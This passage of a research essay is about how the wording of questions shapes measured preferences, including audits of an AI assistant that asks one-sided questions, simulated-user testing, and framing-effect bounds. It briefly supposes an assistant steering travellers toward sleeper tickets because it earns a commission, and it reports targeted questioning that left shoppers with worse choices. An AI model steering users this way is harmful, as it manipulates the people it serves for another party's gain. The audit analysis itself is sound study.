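| Comfort or battery life? | Comfort | Comfort |
| First attribute or comfort? | First attribute | Comfort |

The assistant never asked the last question, which is the only one that distinguishes them. The weights are in the test program, so Li knows that the first shopper got the wrong headphones. An auditor with a real company's transcripts would have no record of the weights.

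Li also had a language model judge 20 of the targeted conversations, chosen at random. It rated all 20 recommendations consistent with the visible evidence, although in five of them the shopper had lost more than 0.05 compared with the best choice. Those ratings were correct, since the recommendations did follow from the answers. The model also judged that all 20 conversations had failed to cover the main trade-off. A reader can therefore tell that a question was one-sided, but not which shoppers it harmed.

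An auditor can still calculate the largest loss a recommendation could cause. If a shopper has said only that comfort matters more than battery life, they may care about nothing but the first attribute. Pair B would then be worth 0.3725 to them and pair A 0.9, so they could lose as much as 0.5275 if the assistant recommends B. If the assistant instead asks them to choose between the first attribute and comfort, the loss from the better recommendation is at most 0.0275, whichever way they answer.

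Li accepted a recommendation only if this worst-case loss was 0.05 or less. Of the 40 cases, 34 passed after a neutral question but only 16 after a targeted one. When a case failed, the assistant also asked a neutral question. With this safeguard, the average loss fell to 0.0008, the same as when the assistant asked the neutral question first. The calculation also relies on knowing the exact formula for a shopper's utility and on the shopper answering honestly.

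Simulated respondents can also answer several alternative questions from the same point in a conversation, whereas a real person's first answer might affect the rest. *PCQC* (2026) uses this to train a model that interviews patients. The model proposes two or more questions, and a simulated patient with a fixed set of medical facts answers all of them. Only one question and its answer enter the conversation, but the training algorithm can compare how much each would have helped with the diagnosis. A tester could use the same arrangement to find the turn at which two questioning policies start to produce different records.

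These respondents are built so that they cannot be swayed, so a policy that changed a fifth of all real travellers' minds would still pass the test if it covered the right subjects. The tester could program respondents to be suggestible, but the size of the effect would then depend on how suggestible the tester made them. Using a language model to play the traveller avoids that choice, but it helps only if the model responds to questions as people do.

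### How far simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models acting as customers with 451 people. They all dealt with the same AI agent on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The paper combined measures of conversational behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into an index of similarity to people, from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

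The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. More realistic instructions, meant to fix this, made some features more human but lowered one model's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

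Simulated customers also tended to reveal too much at once, which would be a serious flaw in a test for selective coverage. If a simulated traveller mentions a tight budget without being asked, an assistant that never asks about money will still record it, so the test will overrate the assistant. Li's shoppers have the opposite flaw, because they only answer the question. A real shopper might have added that comfort matters more than battery life but sound quality matters most, so Li's design could exaggerate the harm.

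In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that results also depend on which model plays the customer. With the same agent and shopping tasks, changing that model moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. They had chosen the tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty. With people in the United States, it averaged 45.2%, but the rates at each level differed from those in simulation by 15.1 points on average. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance probably explains part of these differences, because the researchers had sorted the tasks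 using only five simulated runs of each.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Its average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group. A developer who tested only with simulated customers could therefore overlook a policy that serves one group badly.

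Participants in both studies followed instructions about what to ask for. The results therefore show how people and simulators pursue a given goal, but not whether a simulator has realistic preferences of its own or changes them when a person would.

A simulator can be useful for comparing policies without resembling people in every way. If it is too polite under both policies, the gap between them may still be right. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents broadly in simulation, then check the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks. For the travel assistant, about 90 people per arm would be enough to detect a true 20-point gap between the comfort and price questions four times out of five. If the simulated travellers show a similar gap, the developer has some reason to use them to screen small variations on those questions. A new policy that flatters travellers,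 or tires them with 30 questions, may affect people in ways the first comparison didn't test.

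## What can be concluded once answers are known to depend on the questions

A railway runs a randomized experiment and finds that 50% of travellers choose the sleeper after questions about comfort and 30% after questions about price. It still has to decide how many sleeper carriages to run. It could average the two figures and plan for 40%, but that is right only if half of the travellers whose choice depends on the questions really want the sleeper, and the experiment doesn't show what those travellers want.

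Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out how much we can learn from the two figures. Their method starts from *consistent respondents*, people who would give the same answer under every version the researcher compares.

### Four assumptions and what follows from them

Their example is a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Under an opt-in policy it needs each customer's permission, and under an opt-out policy it can go ahead unless the customer objects. In the example, 40% of customers agree under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. Each customer sees only one of the policies. The analysis needs four assumptions:

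| Assumption | What it means for the company | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The version does not alter the preference | The default doesn't change whether a customer wants to share data | Customers take the default as advice |
| Random assignment | Customers under the two policies are alike | The company tries opt-out only where people worry less about privacy |
| Consistent respondents choose what they prefer | Someone who would refuse under both policies wants privacy | The customer misunderstands both forms in the same way |
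| The version pushes everyone one way | Nobody agrees under opt-in but refuses under opt-out | Some customers reject whatever the company has chosen for them |

A customer who agrees under opt-in has gone against the default. Opt-out could only have made that customer more likely to agree, so the customer is consistent and wants to share. These people make up 40% of the population. By the same reasoning, the 35% who refuse under opt-out would also have refused under opt-in. If p1 is the share who agree under opt-out and p0 the share who agree under opt-in,

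consistent respondents = p0 + (1 − p1) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75,

and the share of consistent respondents who prefer to share their data is

p0 ÷ (p0 + 1 − p1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.75 = 0.53.

The other 25% follow the default, so their choices are not evidence of what they want. The proportion of the whole population that wants to share is therefore between 40%, if none of these people do, and 65%, if all of them do. For the railway, 80% of travellers are consistent and 37.5% of those prefer the sleeper, so between 30% and 50% of all travellers prefer it.

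Averaging the results from two wordings can change a decision. Goldin and Reck mention a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose the threshold is two thirds, 70% of voters would vote the same way under either wording, and 70% of those consistent voters support the proposal. If the other voters follow the wording, support is 79% with one wording and 49% with the other. Giving each wording to half the voters produces 64% support, so the proposal fails even though 70% of the consistent voters favour it.

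Goldin and Reck wrote about choices, but the same reasoning can apply to records that differ because of selective coverage. In the earlier example, the assistant that asked only about lying flat recorded the sleeper for 90% of travellers, and the one that asked only about saving £70 recorded it for 5%. The assumptions hold there because nobody said no to the advantage of the ticket they wanted. The share who want the sleeper must therefore be between 5% and 90%. The true share was 40%, so the range is correct but too wide to be much use.

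### When some people move the other way

Without the one-way assumption, a majority can choose the sleeper under both versions even if most travellers prefer the coach. Of 1,000 travellers, suppose that 200 always choose the sleeper and 450 choose it only after the comfort questions. The other 350 choose it only after the price questions, perhaps because talk of saving money makes them want a treat. The sleeper then gets 65% after the comfort questions and 55% after the price questions. But if the 800 travellers who change their answers would all be better off on the coach, 80% of travellers prefer the coach.

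Without the one-way assumption, the share of the population that prefers an option can be anywhere from p0 + p1 − 1 to p0 + p1, with the limits cut off at 0% and 100%. The range widens from 40–65% to 5–100% in the privacy example and becomes 0–80% in the railway example.

The estimate for consistent respondents is more reliable. The method counts people who move against the general trend as consistent, with half on each side, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. The true figure in the privacy example is therefore at least 53%.

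### What employees wanted from a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied the method to pension enrolment at a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the plan, and 49.1% did. After that, the firm enrolled them unless they objected, and 85.9% took part. The firm didn't assign employees to the two rules at random, but those hired before and after the change had similar characteristics.

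On the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The figure for all employees depends on what the analyst is willing to assume about the rest:

| What the analyst assumes | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three assumptions only | 35.0% to 100% |
| All four assumptions | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also, employees who follow the default are no keener to enrol than the others | 49.1% to 77.7% |
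| Also, employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences whether or not they follow the default | 75.0% |
| Also, within each such group, employees follow the default when they have little at stake | 69.2% |

Some evidence supports the assumption about keenness. Employees earning more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning less than $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. The people who followed the default therefore came disproportionately from groups with less interest in the plan.

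These estimates suggest that most young, low-paid employees preferred not to enrol. They may have given too much weight to having money now. They would make that mistake under either default, so the method would wrongly count it as a preference. But they may also have expected to leave within two years, before the employer's contributions became theirs. Goldin and Reck found that groups whose members tended to stay for two years had a much stronger preference for enrolling. They take this as a sign that the estimates reflect sensible expectations, although impatient people might also change jobs more often, which could produce the same pattern.

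A researcher can learn more about people who follow the default by making them less likely to follow it. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for the privacy example. In a randomly chosen group for whom the decision is made easier, say by a simpler form, 45% agree under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. Now 95% of customers are consistent, and the possible share of the whole population who want to share their data narrows to 45–50%. The simpler form made another 20% of customers consistent and raised the share who agree under opt-in by five percentage points, so a quarter of those newly consistent customers want to share their data.

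The railway could try something similar by showing half the travellers a side-by-side comparison of price and comfort before they choose. That would work only if the comparison helps people act on what they want without changing it.

### Counting only the choices that hold

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge what is better for people without claiming to know the preferences behind their choices. One option counts as better for a person than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. If Ana picks the sleeper after the comfort questions and the coach after the price questions, neither counts as better for her. The analyst accepts that ambiguity but still respects her choices wherever they agree.

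Bernheim and Rangel's rule can still give useful answers. Ana might pay up to £50 extra for the sleeper if the assistant has just mentioned a low number, and up to £90 if it has mentioned a high one. Under the rule, the sleeper is better for her at £30 extra, and the coach is better at £100. The rule doesn't rank the two only when the extra charge is between £50 and £90. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a cycle, in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A. They also prove that no other rule that always accepts people's own choices can tell more options apart.

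Analysts first have to decide which features belong to the option and which belong only to the circumstances of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would remain if somebody else made the choice. If somebody else chose for Ana, a red car would still be red, but the choice would no longer be one Ana made after four questions about legroom.

Their framework also lets an analyst set aside choices made while people were confused or manipulated. The railway might exclude every answer that followed a false statement about the fare. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state and justify such exclusions, since anyone free to discard inconvenient answers afterwards could reach almost any conclusion.

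The rule supports no conclusion about the people whom the questions affect most. Goldin and Reck make this objection, and add that researchers usually see each person's choices under only one version of the questions, so they can't tell whose choices conflict. With the one-way assumption, the railway can count the travellers whose choice depends on the questions, but it still doesn't know whether Ana is one of them.

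### Asking the same person both ways

Asking Ana both versions may not settle the matter, because her first answer may affect her second. A common precaution is to counterbalance the order, so that half the travellers get the comfort version first and half get the price version first. Comparing the two groups can show whether the order affected their answers, though it doesn't remove the effect.

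Take the original 1,000 travellers, of whom 200 go along with the questions. Assume that half of those 200 stick to their first answer when the assistant asks again. The shares choosing the sleeper would be:

| | After the comfort questions | After the price questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 50% | 30% |
| Second answers | 40% | 40% |

The first answers show the true 20-point effect, while the second show none. An analyst who pooled them would report a 10-point effect. Only 100 travellers would change their answer, so the researcher would miss half of the people the questions could sway.

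Some people will also change their answer for reasons unrelated to the version. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them returned two to four weeks later. Among those who saw the same questions and sums of money both times, only 72.5% of the initial choices matched across the two sessions.

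A study of inconsistency needs a group that gets the same version of the question twice, to show how often people change their answers even when the question stays the same. A delay between the two rounds makes it harder to repeat an answer from memory, but people's circumstances and wishes may also change in that time.

### Letting people reconsider

Benjamin and colleagues mainly wanted to see what people do when they learn that their answers conflict. They had students choose between the same investments in seven formats. In one comparison, 25% chose one option when a diagram showed the risks in stages, and 43% chose it when the diagram showed only the overall odds.

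The researchers then showed students their conflicting choices side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could change one choice, both or neither. Those who attended both sessions resolved 46.0% of the conflicts they saw. They also saw pairs that already agreed, and changed only 1.9% of those. Over the two sessions, conflicts fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of all possible conflicts.

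One kind of conflict didn't decline. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and the rate of this conflict was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some people may care about what they gave up, although logically an option that is no longer available shouldn't matter.

These results don't show that the revised choices are closer to what the students wanted. Someone who only wished to look consistent would also fix the conflicting pairs and leave the matching ones alone. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have added pressure. It told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, which hints at a mistake.

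Comparing the two sessions gives better evidence. The share of choices that matched across sessions rose from 68.1% before reconsideration to 72.2% after it, a statistically clear but small increase. If students were only making their answers consistent within each session, they could have settled on different answers each time.

Other experiments asked people whether they accepted the principle before showing them the conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), participants said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and could later revise choices that broke those rules. They selected standard rules of rational choice about 85% of the time and opposite rules only 10% of the time. Many then changed their choices to follow the rules they had selected.

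*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time. For just two of the six standard rules, people were reliably more likely to revise choices that broke the rule than choices that broke its opposite. One was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The other says that removing an option nobody picked shouldn't change the choice. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second of these, with smaller effects.

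Bayle and colleagues suspect that people don't notice when they break the more complicated rules. If so, a person who leaves a conflict unresolved hasn't necessarily endorsed it. But explaining too much is risky. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that existing methods all involve some "education" or "preaching", so they may teach people what to want.

Showing both versions at once, before people have answered either, avoids confronting them with a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues review two experiments that described a risky choice in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. When both descriptions were shown, the share choosing the risky option fell between the shares for each description alone. The political scientist James Druckman, who ran one of the experiments, treated the combined version as free of the influence of either wording. The researchers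 who ran the other concluded more cautiously that when a person's answers conflict, the data are not enough to establish what that person prefers.

### If the question forms the preference

All these methods are meant to find a preference that exists apart from the questions. Slovic and his fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering. If Ana does this, the first of the four assumptions is false. In that case she really does want the sleeper after thinking about comfort and the coach after thinking about price, so neither set of questions is neutral.

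The objection also applies to people whose answers stay the same. A consistent respondent has given, or would give, the same answer under two versions, but might answer differently under a third version about safety. The range of 30% to 50% also loses its original meaning, because it was supposed to contain the true share of travellers who prefer the sleeper, and 200 of the 1,000 may have no true preference.

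The same objection also applies to asking Ana to compare her answers and reconsider them, because that is one more way of questioning her. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised a choice, 45.7% of the responses were that they had made a mistake at first. Another 38.4% were "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues think these students had come to understand their preferences better, but the reply fits just as well with the experiment having created the preferences it recorded.

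The first assumption can also fail for the more ordinary reason that a question may carry information. If the assistant keeps asking about sleep, Ana might reasonably infer that the overnight coach is noisy. *Against extensionality* argues that some framing effects are rational, and McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, link such effects to incomplete preferences and to the information a wording reveals. Ana's inference could still mislead her if the assistant asked about sleep only because it earns a commission on sleeper tickets.

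Goldin and Reck considered this possibility for pensions, where employees might have treated automatic enrolment as advice. They cite evidence that employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically didn't switch to the new default contribution rate, which they might have done if they had seen it as a recommendation. No such evidence exists for the hypothetical travel assistant, so its developer would have to test whether travellers infer anything about the coach from the questions.

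Defenders of preference measurement can reply that preferences people construct may still be stable enough to use. If Ana sees both of her answers, thinks about them, settles on the coach and gives the same answer a month later, the railway has a good reason to record the coach, whether she discovered that preference or made it. In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, reflection made answers slightly more repeatable, which modestly supports this reply. More than a quarter of the choices still differed between sessions, although most of the students faced different sums of money the second time.

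Another reply is to declare a baseline, such as a fixed questionnaire, without claiming that it is neutral. If the railway announces in advance that its questionnaire will have as many questions about comfort as about price, critics may object that this balance is unfair or that safety should be included, but they will at least know what they are disagreeing with.

The most cautious option is to report a range instead of a single figure. The railway can say that 30% of travellers choose the sleeper after either set of questions, 50% choose the coach after either, and the choice of the other 20% depends on which set the assistant asks. These figures describe only what people would choose, so they rely on random assignment and the one-way assumption, but not on there being a true preference behind each answer. With 500 people in each arm, sampling error widens the range for the sleeper from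 30–50% to about 26–54%.

Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. If the sleeper carriages pay for themselves when 20% of travellers use them, the railway can run them whichever questions its assistant asks. If they need 40%, whether the railway should run them depends on which questions the assistant asks, and analysing the same answers further won't change that.
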